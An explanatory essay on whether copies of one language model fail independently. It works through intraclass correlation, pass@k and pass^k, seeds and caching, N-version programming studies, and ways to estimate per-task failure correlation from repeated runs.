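# Whether sampling randomness makes copies of one language model fail independently

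## How a language model's runs differ and what independent failure means

A large language model writes text one small piece at a time and picks each piece partly at random, so the same request can produce a right answer on one attempt and a wrong one on the next. Developers therefore retry after a failure, let several copies of a model vote on an answer, or test a system repeatedly and report that every trial passed. How useful these practices are depends on how often copies of one model fail together.

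Suppose a model fails 10% of the time and three copies do the same task. If the copies fail independently, all three fail in 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 of cases, which is 0.1%. If they always fail on the same tasks, all three fail 10% of the time, and the second and third copies add nothing. The 10% failure rate alone is compatible with either figure or almost anything between. How often all three fail depends on whether failures come from bad luck in each copy's own random choices or from the difficulty of the task they share.

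### How a model produces a run

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) describes the process as a loop. A neural network takes the request and the text written so far and gives every possible next token a probability. A sampler then uses a random number to pick one token. That token is added to the text, and the network computes new probabilities for the longer text. The loop continues until the sampler picks a special token that marks the end.

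Suppose someone asks for the capital of Australia, and the network gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.70, "Sydney" 0.25 and "Melbourne" 0.05. A simple sampler draws a random number uniformly between 0 and 1, and picks "Canberra" if the number is below 0.70, "Sydney" if it is between 0.70 and 0.95, and "Melbourne" if it is higher. A copy that draws 0.31 correctly answers "Canberra", while a copy that draws 0.84 wrongly answers "Sydney". The second copy then chooses its next token based on text that includes "Sydney", so one early draw can determine the rest of a long answer, which may well go on to describe Sydney's harbour.

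A setting called temperature sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the model draws each token. Some models no longer let users change it. For example, OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models, lists Claude Opus 4.7 as ignoring the setting.

A run is one complete answer or, when the model works as an agent, the whole sequence of steps it takes, such as opening files or executing code and then reading the results. The input is everything the model reads before it writes: the operator's standing instructions, the request, and any earlier conversation. Rewording the request changes the input, even if the task stays the same.

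Copies of a model have the same weights, the numbers fixed in training that determine what probabilities the network assigns to text. They usually have the same standing instructions and temperature too. In a commercial service, they may also share document retrieval, filters, caching and request routing. In *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, Zhao (2026) counts all of these, along with weights and instructions, as parts of the configuration that an assessor has to specify. Copies normally do not share the random numbers used in sampling.

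That last condition matters because two copies that received the same random numbers on the same input would write the same answer, so they would fail or succeed together every time. In the scheme of Corvelo Benz and colleagues, the random numbers are separate from the weights, and the model, the input and the random values together determine the answer. When they compare different models, they deliberately give them the same random numbers so that no model gets luckier draws than another. With separate draws, two copies can answer the same request differently. Corvelo Benz and colleagues imagine an evaluator who unknowingly compares a model with itself. On some requests one copy will be right and the other wrong, and the evaluator may need a great many answers before concluding that neither is better.

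Three answers in one reply are also different from three runs. In *Can LLMs Generate Random Numbers?*, Renda, Hopkins and Carbin (2023) distinguish repeated draws from one fixed prompt from a list written in a single reply. In a list, the first answer is part of the model's input when it generates the second, so a mistake in the first can carry over. Separate requests avoid this if each one triggers a new draw. A service that stored the first answer and returned it for the second request would produce two identical texts from one run.

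### What counts as a failure

Measuring a failure rate requires a rule for telling failures from successes. A run might count as a success if its output matches a reference answer, passes a suite of software tests, or is judged correct by a person or another language model. For an agent, the rule also has to specify what to check. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a flight-booking agent that may end its work by saying that the flight is booked. The outcome that matters is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database.

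As Zhao stresses, the verdict on a run is distinct from whether the run actually failed, because the checking procedure can miss real failures and mark acceptable work as wrong. Test suites make both errors, even though they look like the safest choice. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, had models write programs for LeetCode, a website of programming exercises, and counted a run as a success only if the site's checker accepted the program. The checker's hidden tests cannot cover every case, so a faulty program may pass. The checker also rejects programs that run too slowly, and because timing varies, identical code can receive different verdicts.

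Language models that act as judges vary in the same way. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 pick the better answer in each of a fixed set of pairs, then repeated the test with nothing changed. Some verdicts changed the second time, but the overall score hardly moved because changes in opposite directions mostly cancelled out. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) saw changing verdicts from several judge models, even with the version fixed and the temperature at zero, the setting at which a model is supposed to take the most likely token every time. Ayyagari suspects that the cause is how cloud services batch and distribute requests, but did not isolate it. For agents, the computing resources that a test setup provides can also shift the pass rate, according to Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*.

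Errors of this kind can make copies appear to fail together less often or more often than they really do. If a judge makes fresh random mistakes on each answer, two copies that wrote the same wrong answer may get different verdicts, so their failures will look less connected than they are. A fixed flaw in the test can make failures look more connected. Anthropic describes tasks that ask for a script without specifying a file location, while the tests pass only if the script is in one particular place. Every copy that saves the script elsewhere will fail, even if it follows all the instructions. For this reason, Anthropic treats a task that a strong model never solves over many attempts as more likely broken than too hard.

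### The product rule

Independence has an exact meaning in probability theory. Two events A and B are independent if the chance that both happen equals the product of their separate chances:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B)

If A has a nonzero probability, this is equivalent to saying that learning A happened does not change the probability of B. For three events to be independent, the rule must hold for each pair and for all three together.

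Two tosses of a fair coin pass the test because each has a 1/2 chance of landing tails and both land tails in 1/4 of cases, which equals 1/2 × 1/2. Tosses of a weighted coin pass too. If the coin lands tails 10% of the time, two tosses both land tails in 1% of cases and three tosses all do in 0.1%, which is the lower of the two figures for the three copies. Anyone who quotes that figure is assuming that the copies fail independently, as tosses of this coin do.

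Suppose two pupils have studied from the same ten-chapter book and both skipped chapter seven, but know everything else perfectly. The teacher picks a chapter at random and asks both pupils the same question from it, in separate rooms. Each has a 10% chance of failing, because each fails only if the question comes from chapter seven. The product rule would give a 1% chance that both fail, but the true chance is 10%, because whenever one fails the other does too.

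Running copies of a language model on separate machines, with no communication between them, doesn't guarantee that they fail independently. The copies had the same training, so they have the same gaps in what they learned. Pupils who used the same textbook and skipped the same chapters can likewise make the same mistakes without copying from each other.

Copies of an ordinary deterministic program fail together. As Zhao points out, a fault in such a program, if the program is unchanged, appears every time a given input arrives under the same conditions. The only uncertainty is which inputs will arrive. Three copies are therefore exactly as good as one. A language model adds a second source of chance, the random numbers used in sampling, which makes its copies' failures somewhat more independent. How much more must be established for each system and each kind of work. Zhao compares several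 such estimation problems, including coin tosses and language model services, and treats independence as an assumption that needs a justification, which running more tests does not supply.

### One given input, or an input from varied work

The product rule does hold for the pupils once the teacher has picked the question. If the question comes from chapter seven, each pupil is certain to fail, so the chance that both fail is 1 × 1 = 1. If it comes from any other chapter, each is certain to pass, and the chance that both fail is 0 × 0 = 0. The rule broke down earlier only because nobody yet knew the question, so you could tell from one pupil's failure that it had come from chapter seven.

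The same thing happens when failure depends partly on luck. Suppose that instead of skipping one of the ten chapters, the pupils both skim the same two, and each guesses on any question from those two, with an even chance of being right. Each pupil still fails 10% of the time (2/10 × 1/2). When a question comes from a skimmed chapter, their guesses are independent, so both fail in a quarter of cases. Across all questions, the chance that both fail is 2/10 × 1/4, or 5%, which is five times what the product rule gives. With a third pupil who also skims those chapters and guesses, the chance that all three fail is 2.5%. This is one of many possible answers to the question about the three copies, and it is far from both 0.1% and 10%.

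So "do the copies fail independently?" is two questions, and people often answer one when they have been asked the other.

One question is whether two runs on the same input fail independently. Suppose a lawyer asks a model to summarise a contract, the model gets it wrong, and the lawyer runs exactly the same input again. Only the random draws can differ between the two runs, so if each run makes its own draws, the runs fail independently. That does not make a retry useful, because if the model fails on this contract 99 times in 100, the second run will almost certainly fail too.

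Independence can also be judged across tasks that vary in difficulty. For example, a company might send every customer complaint to two copies of a model, with some complaints much harder than others. When one copy fails, the other is usually more likely to fail too, because the first failure is evidence that the complaint they both received is a hard one. If each copy instead received its own complaint, picked separately from the same stream, this link would disappear.

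A failure rate of 10% belongs to the second setting. It is an average over some collection of inputs, so it depends on which inputs are included. Two people who use the same program in different ways can see quite different failure rates, which is why Zhao ties reliability to the user. Each input also has its own failure probability, the share of runs that would fail if someone ran that input many times. As Wang (2025) observes in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, people can measure this probability for a language model because each new run starts without any memory of the last. It is mostly hypothetical for a human pupil, who would remember having seen the question.

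Wang separates the variation between answers to one question from the variation between questions. Only the first matters in Wang's example of a driving theory test where the authorities publish all the questions in advance, because a candidate needs to pass only those questions. In most tests, the examiner wants to know how the candidate would do on other questions of the same kind, so the choice of questions matters too. Zhou and colleagues make the same distinction for their programming exercises. If a score describes how a model does on that fixed set of problems, only the random sampling of its answers makes the score uncertain. If the score also stands for new problems, the choice of problems adds uncertainty that no number of repeated runs will remove.

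The two questions are easy to confuse, even when the distinction is clear. Anthropic's guide to testing agents notes that each task has its own success rate, perhaps 90% on one and 50% on another. It then cubes a 75% success rate per trial to get a 42% chance that three trials all succeed. This is correct for one task with a 75% success rate, but it can be wrong if 75% is the agent's average over varied tasks and all three trials are on the same task. For example, an agent that always succeeds on half of the tasks and succeeds half the time on the rest also averages 75%, but three trials on a randomly chosen task all succeed about 56% of the time.

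## Independent given the input, dependent across inputs

Two runs on exactly the same input fail independently if three conditions hold. The copies have the same weights, which do not change between runs. Each copy draws its own random numbers. The copies share no other state that can vary, such as a stored answer or a file that both can edit.

### Why runs on one input fail independently

Let x be the input and U the list of all random numbers a copy uses during its run. A long answer may need thousands of draws, one per token, but we can treat the list as a single random value. Once the weights and the input are fixed, whether a run fails depends only on U, and p(x) is the total probability of the values of U that lead to failure.

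A second copy draws its own list, U′. The two lists are independent, and "the first copy fails" is a fact about U alone, while "the second copy fails" is a fact about U′ alone. Therefore

P(both fail on x) = p(x) × p(x) = p(x)²

In the earlier example, a model asked for the capital of Australia names the wrong city 30% of the time. With separate draws, two copies are both wrong 9% of the time, and three copies are all wrong 2.7% of the time.

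The argument assumes nothing about how the model reasons. Even two very different models with separate draws would fail independently on one fixed request x, so both would fail with probability p_A(x) × p_B(x). Two copies of one model share weights and therefore have the same p(x), which matters a great deal once the input varies.

If chance also affects the grading, which Corvelo Benz and colleagues model with a separate random term, the graders need separate draws as well. For example, the verdicts would be dependent if a single overloaded test machine slowed down both runs.

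### How the conditions can fail

Computers usually produce random numbers with a formula that starts from a number called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. vLLM, a program for running language models on one's own machines, uses seed 0 unless the user picks another. According to vLLM's *Reproducibility*, results then stay consistent from one launch to the next, even at temperatures above zero. A researcher who restarts the program and repeats a test may therefore get the same answers again. vLLM does not guarantee exact reproduction without further settings, so the answers may match only in part. The two sets of runs are then partly dependent, which is harder to spot than exact duplicates.

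SGLang, a similar program, lets users attach a seed to each request. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that this allows deterministic output at temperatures above zero. This helps users reproduce results, but ten runs of the same prompt with the same seed then produce identical outputs.

A stored answer has the same effect. Inspect, the testing software of the UK's AI Security Institute, can save a model's outputs and reuse them for identical requests. Testers often put each question to a model several times, and Inspect calls each pass through the questions an epoch. By default, Inspect treats the epoch number as part of the request, so each pass gets new answers. UK AISI's *Caching* also describes an option that turns this off, in which case a question repeated ten times could return the same answer ten times. Prompt caching,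 which many providers offer, doesn't cause this problem because it reuses only the processing of the input, and the model still draws a new answer.

The weights may also change without the user noticing. UK AISI warns that a model's name can be an alias that points to different versions over time. Two runs a month apart may then come from two models with different failure probabilities.

Changes in the service itself are harder to rule out. InfoQ (2025) reported that three infrastructure bugs lowered the quality of Claude's answers in August and early September 2025. One bug sent some requests to the wrong type of server. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, this affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first and 16% in the worst hour. The routing was "sticky", so once a user's request had gone to the wrong server, their later requests were likely to go there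 too.

Suppose a request fails 5% of the time on a healthy server and 50% of the time on a wrong one, and 16% of users are on a wrong one. The average failure rate is 12.2%. A user who sends the request twice to the same server sees two failures with probability 0.84 × 0.05² + 0.16 × 0.50², or 4.2%. Squaring the average rate, as if the runs were independent, gives 1.5%. The runs still sample separately, but they share a server whose condition the user doesn't know. If that condition were known and treated as part of the input, the runs would be independent again. The same is true of anything else that two runs share and that varies between occasions.

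Corvelo Benz and colleagues deliberately give both models the same random draws, a method they call coupled generation. In their example, they ask two of Meta's Llama models, a small one and a larger one, whether tomatoes are fruits. With separate draws the small model answers "True" and the larger one "False", but with shared draws both answer "True". Because the shared randomness shifts both models' scores in the same direction, less of the difference between the scores is noise. On any one request, the variance of that difference falls by twice the covariance that the shared draws create. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark, coupling reduced the number of samples needed to compare models by up to 40%.

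Corvelo Benz and colleagues state the variance formula for requests drawn at random. In that setting, the formula should count only the covariance within each request, because two models that receive the same hard and easy requests have correlated scores even if their sampling randomness is separate. When copies of a model satisfy all four conditions, the only remaining correlation comes from these shared requests.

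### Letting the input vary

Suppose now that an input arrives from some varied stream of work and that two copies both receive it. Whatever the input is, both fail with probability p(x)². Before anyone knows which input it will be, the chance that both fail is the mean of p(x)² over the stream. The mean of a square always equals the square of the mean plus the variance, and the mean of p(x) is the average failure rate, q. So

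P(both fail) = q² + Var(p)

The product rule gives only the q² part of the probability that two copies both fail. The rest is the input variance, which measures how much the failure probability varies across inputs.

To express this as a correlation, write 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. The outcome of one run has variance q(1 − q). The covariance between two runs is P(both fail) − q², which is Var(p). Dividing the covariance by the variance gives the intraclass correlation:

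ρ = Var(p) / (q(1 − q))

The total variance q(1 − q) is the sum of the input variance and the sampling variance, which is the mean of p(x)(1 − p(x)). So ρ is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between inputs. It is 0 if the model has the same failure probability on every input, and 1 if it always fails on some inputs and never fails on the rest.

The repeat-failure probability follows from dividing P(both fail) by q:

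P(second run fails, given that the first failed) = q + ρ(1 − q)

The second run behaves as if it repeats the first run's result with probability ρ and otherwise fails independently at the average rate.

With more than two runs, the method is the same: multiply on each input, then average over inputs. The probability that all k runs succeed and the probability that at least one succeeds are

pass^k = mean of (1 − p(x))^k

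pass@k = 1 − mean of p(x)^k

When k is 2 or more, variation between inputs raises pass^k above (1 − q)^k and lowers pass@k below 1 − q^k. The earlier agent with a 75% average passes all three trials at a rate above 0.75^3 because its failures are concentrated on half of the tasks, leaving more tasks with no failures.

Correlation also reduces how much repeated runs reveal about the average. If m runs were all on separate, independently chosen inputs, their mean outcome would have variance q(1 − q)/m. If all m runs are on one input, each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs of runs adds a covariance of ρq(1 − q) to the variance of the total, and the variance of the mean becomes

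(q(1 − q)/m) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The effective number of runs is therefore

m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

As m grows, the effective sample size approaches 1/ρ and never exceeds it. With ρ = 0.5, even a million runs on one input estimate the average failure rate no more precisely than two runs on separate inputs. For n independently chosen inputs with m runs each, the effective sample size is n times as large. These limits apply only to estimating q. When estimating p(x) for one particular input, the m runs are m independent trials.

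The correlation between copies can't be negative, because their covariance is a variance. Each input is equally hard for both copies, so one copy's failure is never evidence that the other will do better than usual. It can be for two different models, if they are weak on different inputs.

Copies' failures can be negatively correlated only if their random draws are linked. Suppose one copy in the Australian example uses a random number u and the other uses 1 − u. The first names the wrong city if u is above 0.70, and the second if u is below 0.30. Each is still wrong 30% of the time, but they are never both wrong. With separate draws, the copies' failures are positively correlated across varied inputs unless p(x) is the same for practically every input, in which case they are independent.

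### Three models that fail 10% of the time

Three hypothetical models each fail 10% of the time on average but spread their failures differently across inputs. The even model fails 10% of the time on every input. The all-or-nothing model always fails on 10% of inputs and never on the rest. The mixed model always fails on 5% of inputs and fails 5.26% of the time on the rest, for an average of 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0526 ≈ 10%.

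| | Even | All-or-nothing | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between two runs, ρ | 0 | 1 | 0.47 |
| Two runs on one input both fail | 1% | 10% | 5.3% |
| Second run fails, given that the first failed | 10% | 100% | 53% |
| Three runs all fail | 0.1% | 10% | 5.0% |
| At least one of three succeeds (pass@3) | 99.9% | 90% | 95.0% |
| All three succeed (pass^3) | 72.9% | 90% | 80.8% |
| Effective number of runs, for ten on one input | 10 | 1 | 1.9 |

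A test that runs each input once can't distinguish these models, however many inputs it uses, because it would measure a failure rate of about 10% for each of them.

For the mixed model, half of all failures come from inputs that always fail, and half are chance failures on the other inputs. After one failure, the probability that the input always fails is 50%. After two, it is 95%, so a third run will almost certainly fail too. A second run cuts the probability that every run fails from 10% to 5.3%, but a third cuts it only to 5.0%.

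Even together, ρ and q don't determine how often three or more runs all fail. The pupils who skimmed two chapters in ten and guessed on them also failed 10% of the time, and the correlation between two of them is 0.44, close to the mixed model's 0.47. Yet three such pupils all fail 2.5% of the time, half as often as three runs of the mixed model. Ten pupils all fail 0.02% of the time, compared with 5.0% for ten runs of the model. The difference arises because the pupils always had some chance of guessing correctly, whereas the mixed model has none on its worst inputs. To predict the result of many runs, one needs to know how p(x) is distributed, especially how many inputs have a p(x) close to 1.

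### How copies come to meet the same inputs

These formulas describe copies that receive the same input, as when a user retries a request or lets several copies vote on it. But often each copy works on its own request. If those requests are picked separately, two copies both fail with probability q × q despite their shared weights, provided that q is known.

However, inputs are not always picked separately. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) discuss software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. They think it reasonable to treat successive emergencies as independent, since these are likely to be months apart. Customer requests are seldom independent in this way. If a company changes its prices, thousands of people may write in about the same confusing bill on the same morning.

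Suppose that a model fails on 5% of complaints on ordinary days and on 55% of them on one day in ten, when a wave of unusual complaints comes in. Its average over all days is 10%. Two copies that answer two different complaints on the same day both fail with probability 0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.55², or 3.25%, which is more than three times what the product rule gives. In general, for two inputs x₁ and x₂ that arrive together,

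P(both fail) = q² + Cov(p(x₁), p(x₂))

The covariance is Var(p) if the inputs are identical and zero if they are unrelated. In a wave, it is usually somewhere in between. The company may care more about the total number of failures on a bad day than about whether any particular pair fails together, and a wave makes that total vary much more than it would if failures were independent. Failures can also become correlated when copies exchange messages as they work, even if the copies began with unrelated inputs.

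Another kind of dependence exists only for an observer who doesn't know q. Suppose a buyer thinks a new model is equally likely to fail 2% of the time or 18% of the time, and so puts the chance of failure on any run at 10%. One copy then fails on a randomly chosen task. This is nine times as likely under the higher rate, so the buyer should now put a 90% chance on 18% and expect the next copy to fail 16.4% of the time, even on an unrelated task. The estimate rises because the buyer has learned something about the weights that all the copies share, not because the model has changed.

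The algebra is the same as before, with uncertainty about q in place of variation in p(x). For the buyer, the chance that both copies fail is 0.10² plus a variance of 0.0064, or 1.64%. For someone who knows the true rate, the chance is either 0.04% or 3.24%, and the copies are independent.

Bruno de Finetti's theorem generalizes this connection. If an observer thinks that the order of a potentially endless series of passes and failures makes no difference, then the observer's probabilities must be the same as if a failure rate were first drawn at random and each outcome then occurred independently at that rate. That rate is p(x) for runs on one unknown input and q for runs on separately drawn inputs.

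### The same problem in software written by different people

Engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. Copying a faulty program gives no protection against its faults, so some designers of critical systems tried N-version programming. Several teams write a program from the same specification without talking to each other. All the programs run on every input, and the system uses the majority's output. The designers expected very high reliability because they assumed that programs written separately would fail independently.

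Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Nine students at one university and eighteen at another each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Every program had to pass 200 randomly generated tests, with a different set for each programmer so that a shared set would not filter out common faults. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program.

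Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the tests. But at least two programs failed on 1,255 of the tests, and eight failed on two of those. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates imply that two or more would have failed on only about 127 tests. Knight and Leveson rejected independence with a test statistic of 100.51, where 2.33 would have been enough for 99% confidence.

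Their preliminary analysis found that every fault shared between programs appeared at both universities, so a common teacher was unlikely to be the cause. Four programmers had assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which fails in borderline cases when precision is limited. More than one programmer had forgotten that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Knight and Leveson warned that their result came from a single small application. They concluded only that N-version programming might be less reliable than the independence assumption predicted, not that it was useless.

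Eckhardt and Lee had published the theory a year earlier, in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985). They considered all the programmers who might write a given program, and defined θ(x) as the proportion of them whose programs would fail on input x. They called θ(x) the intensity of coincident errors; later writers, including Littlewood and colleagues, call it the difficulty function. Two programmers picked at random write programs that fail independently on any given x. On an input picked at random, both programs fail with probability equal to the square of the mean of θ plus the variance of θ. This is the same formula as for copies of a language model, with θ(x) in place of p(x).

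Eckhardt and Lee proved that independence across inputs requires θ(x) to be constant, except on inputs that have no chance of occurring. To show that this isn't specific to software, they described two coins that each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% of the time under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails together 26% of the time instead of 25%. They also pointed out that rare failures need not be nearly independent, because the departure from independence depends on how much θ varies, not on how low it is.

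Assuming independence can cause the largest relative error for very reliable systems. In a small example by Littlewood and colleagues, the average program fails on 0.58% of inputs. The product rule gives a chance of about 0.003% that two programs both fail, but the true chance is 0.37%, 110 times as high. In an example by Eckhardt and Lee, the average program fails on two in 10,000 inputs. If failures were independent, a majority vote among five programs would fail on less than one in a billion inputs. With a plausible variation in θ, it takes seventeen programs to reach that level.

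The same equations apply to language models, but the randomness enters at a different point. In Eckhardt and Lee's model, chance operates only when somebody writes the program, and the finished program either always fails on a given input or never does. Two particular programs might therefore fail on different inputs and never fail together, even though an average pair fails together more often than the product rule predicts. With a language model, chance operates again on every run. Copies with separate draws have no lasting differences, so no pair is less likely than another to fail together.

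When a language model writes software, the randomness again enters during the writing, and rerunning the finished program involves no new draws from the model. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the 1986 experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents using various models and three programming languages. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. Ron and colleagues traced many of the joint failures to especially hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

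Software engineers can also make their programs more different by requiring teams to use different methods, such as different programming languages. Littlewood and colleagues describe an extension of the theory to this case. Each method has its own difficulty function, and the variance in the formula becomes a covariance between the two functions. The covariance can be negative in principle, if inputs that are hard under one method tend to be easy under the other, but they saw no way to justify assuming this in a real system. Copies of one language model share a single p(x), so the term remains a variance and can't be negative.

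Copies of one model have the advantage that a tester can measure p(x) with repeated runs. Littlewood and colleagues thought it unlikely that anyone could estimate θ(x) for a new project, since that would require many independently written programs.

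## How much of the failure two runs share on single-answer tasks

On tasks that need only one answer, such as writing a short program or solving a maths problem, a model mostly fails on the same tasks from one run to the next. Zhou and colleagues' programming exercises give the most detailed figures.

### Five runs on each of 99 programming problems

Zhou and colleagues gave 16 models the 100 newest free problems on LeetCode as of March 2026. Each model tried each problem five times with a detailed prompt and five times with a shorter one, at a temperature of 0.3 wherever the provider allowed it. The researchers dropped one problem because some requests for it got no response, which left 15,840 graded runs. Their medians exclude two models whose settings were inconsistent or outside the team's control.

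The median ρ was 0.74 with the detailed prompt and 0.77 with the shorter one. With the detailed prompt, ρ ranged from 0.59 for Gemini 3 Flash to 0.95 for Qwen-Turbo. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most successful model, failed 13% of its runs and had a ρ of 0.66. If it fails a problem once, a second run on that problem has about a 70% chance of failing, compared with 13% if its failures were independent.

On average, the models passed all five runs or failed all five on 79.7% of the problems. A model that passed 60% of the time on every problem would do this on only 9% of them.

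Most of the variation comes from the problems, so repeating runs does little to make a score more precise as an estimate of performance on new problems. Zhou and colleagues calculated that unlimited repetition would divide the variance of the median model's score by 1.34, which is the limit of 1/ρ on the effective number of runs per problem. This would narrow the confidence interval by only 14%. Treating all 495 runs of a model as independent makes the interval about half as wide as it should be. With correct intervals, 12 of the 15 pairs of adjacent models in the ranking were too close to separate at the 95% level.

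These figures come from one collection of Python problems at one main temperature. Zhou and colleagues note that ρ would probably be lower on a benchmark with more problems of medium difficulty. Individual estimates are also imprecise. For example, the 95% interval for Gemini 3.1 Pro runs from 0.47 to 0.81.

They also assumed that runs on one problem were independent. All five requests went out in the same batch, and nobody recorded the order the provider processed them in. Pass rates differed little between the first, second and later requests, and neighbouring requests agreed no more often than others. But neither check could detect whether the provider had stored one answer and returned it five times, which would make ρ look too high. Random variation in LeetCode's timing checks may make it look too low.

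*ReasonBENCH* (2025) found a similar split in a broader comparison of models and reasoning methods. Differences between benchmarks, systems and items, and a few smaller factors, explained about three quarters of the variance. "Repeat effects" explained only about 1%, but that term captures only shifts that affect a whole pass through a benchmark. Chance differences between runs on a single item fall into the unexplained quarter, so the 1% figure doesn't capture the full effect of sampling.

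### Why sampling can dominate a comparison between models

Wang measures the noise in the difference between two models' scores on the same questions and reports that sampling variance typically exceeds the variance between questions. Subtracting one score from the other removes much of the difficulty that the models share, so this result need not contradict Zhou and colleagues.

If p_A and p_B are the two models' failure probabilities on a question, the variance between questions in the comparison is

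Var(p_A − p_B) = Var(p_A) + Var(p_B) − 2 Cov(p_A, p_B)

The covariance is large when the same questions are hard for both models. The models' sampling variances add, with no covariance term to reduce the total, because each model draws its random numbers separately.

Suppose two models each have an input variance of 0.15 and a sampling variance of 0.05, which gives each a ρ of 0.75. If their failure probabilities have a correlation of 0.9, the difference between their results has an input variance of only 0.03 but a sampling variance of 0.10. Sampling then accounts for 77% of the variance in the difference, compared with 25% of the variance in each model's own results. If the two are copies of the same model, the input variance of the difference is zero and all the variance comes from sampling.

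On MATH500, a set of 500 maths questions, Wang drew about 1,000 answers to each question from every model. For most pairs of models, the choice of questions contributed less than half as much standard error as sampling did. On software repair tasks, it contributed about a sixth as much for two models trained from the same starting point. Averaging repeated answers can therefore make comparisons between two models much more sensitive, even though it adds little to the precision of either model's own score.

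Wang's results also suggest a value of ρ for a single model. Wang found that success rates on individual questions roughly follow a beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two parameters, a and b. For such a distribution,

ρ = 1/(a + b + 1)

Wang's rule of thumb sets a to the model's average accuracy and b to one minus that accuracy, so a + b = 1 and ρ = 0.5. This is lower than any value Zhou and colleagues found with their detailed prompt. The questions were different, and temperature may explain part of the gap. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, Wang found that variance between questions dominated comparisons at a temperature of 0.2, while sampling variance dominated at 0.8.

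### The same model has a different ρ on different tasks

ρ depends on the tasks as much as on the model. Suppose a model fails half the time on each of 100 tasks. Its failure probability is the same on every task, so ρ is 0. If we add 100 tasks on which it never fails, the average failure rate drops to 25%, the input variance rises from zero to 0.0625, and ρ becomes 0.0625/(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.33, even though the model hasn't changed.

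| Tasks | Average failure rate, q | ρ | Second run fails, given that the first failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 that fail half the time | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| The same 100, plus 100 that never fail | 25% | 0.33 | 50% |
| The same 100, plus 900 that never fail | 5% | 0.47 | 50% |
| The same 100, plus 100 that always fail | 75% | 0.33 | 83% |

Adding easy tasks changes ρ but not the chance that a failure repeats, because all the failures still come from the original 100 tasks. Someone deciding whether to retry a failed task therefore needs the repeat-failure probability, or both q and ρ from similar work.

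The choice of tasks may also explain why findings differ on whether better models have higher ρ. In Zhou and colleagues' data, the weakest models had some of the highest values. Qwen-Turbo passed only 35% of its runs, but its ρ was 0.95. Wang found the opposite tendency, because more accurate models tended to have success rates closer to 0 or 1 on individual problems. A high ρ can occur when a weak model fails many problems in every run of a hard test, or when a strong model passes many in every run of an easy one.

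Two runs also seem to share less of their failure when the model reasons for longer. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) took at least 30 samples per question and measured the share of several models' error that was inconsistent from one attempt to the next. This share was larger on questions that needed longer reasoning. It was also larger among a model's longer answers to the same question than among its shorter ones, although accuracy was similar. However, on their multiple-choice tests they also varied the worked examples in the prompt, so some of the inconsistency may come from changes in the input.

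Hägele and colleagues' ratio can't substitute for ρ. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) points out that a model that answers every question correctly eight times out of nine gets the maximum inconsistency score of 1. A model that repeats one wrong answer per question eight times out of nine scores 0.125. Each model is equally likely to fail on every question, so ρ is 0 for both. The ratio depends on whether a model repeats one wrong answer, whereas ρ depends on whether it fails more often on some questions than on others.

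### How to estimate ρ

One run per task gives the average failure rate but not ρ, as with the three hypothetical models that all failed 10% of the time. Running each task twice makes it possible to estimate ρ from how often the two runs disagree.

On a task with failure probability p, one run fails and the other succeeds with probability 2p(1 − p). The average of this over all tasks, D, is twice the sampling variance. Two runs on separately chosen tasks would disagree with probability 2q(1 − q). Therefore

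ρ = 1 − D/(2q(1 − q))

For *Benchmarks in Leipzig*, Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues (2026) collected 100 research-level maths questions and ran GPT-5.5 Pro three times on each. It answered 69 correctly every time, 12 wrongly every time, and 19 with mixed results. The three runs on each question form three pairs, and on a mixed question two of those pairs disagree, which gives 38 disagreements in 300 pairs, or 12.7%. The model failed 21% of its runs, so two runs on separate questions would disagree 33.2% of the time. This gives ρ = 1 − 12.7/33.2, or 0.62.

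The same calculation gives 0.77 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Deep Think. The two values aren't strictly comparable, because Stump and colleagues reran GPT-5.5 Pro when it produced no answer but counted Gemini's missing answers as failures. The question set also excluded many easy questions, because contributors could submit one only if at most three of five leading models had answered it correctly.

One can also estimate ρ from how much the observed failure rate varies across tasks. This overstates ρ unless one subtracts the variation caused by having only a few runs per task. If a model fails half the time on every task, five runs per task will still produce different observed rates by luck, and the uncorrected estimate of ρ will be about 0.2 instead of 0. Adding tasks doesn't remove this error. When Wang used five answers per question to estimate the question variance in comparisons, the uncorrected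 estimates were off by about 70%, even with 2,000 resampled questions.

With the correction, a few runs are enough for a rough estimate. Zhou and colleagues estimated ρ from two runs on half of their problems and compared it with the value on the other half. The average error was 0.10 to 0.11, compared with 0.08 with all five runs. Most of the remaining error came from having only about 50 problems in each half.

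### Why a few runs cannot show that a task never fails

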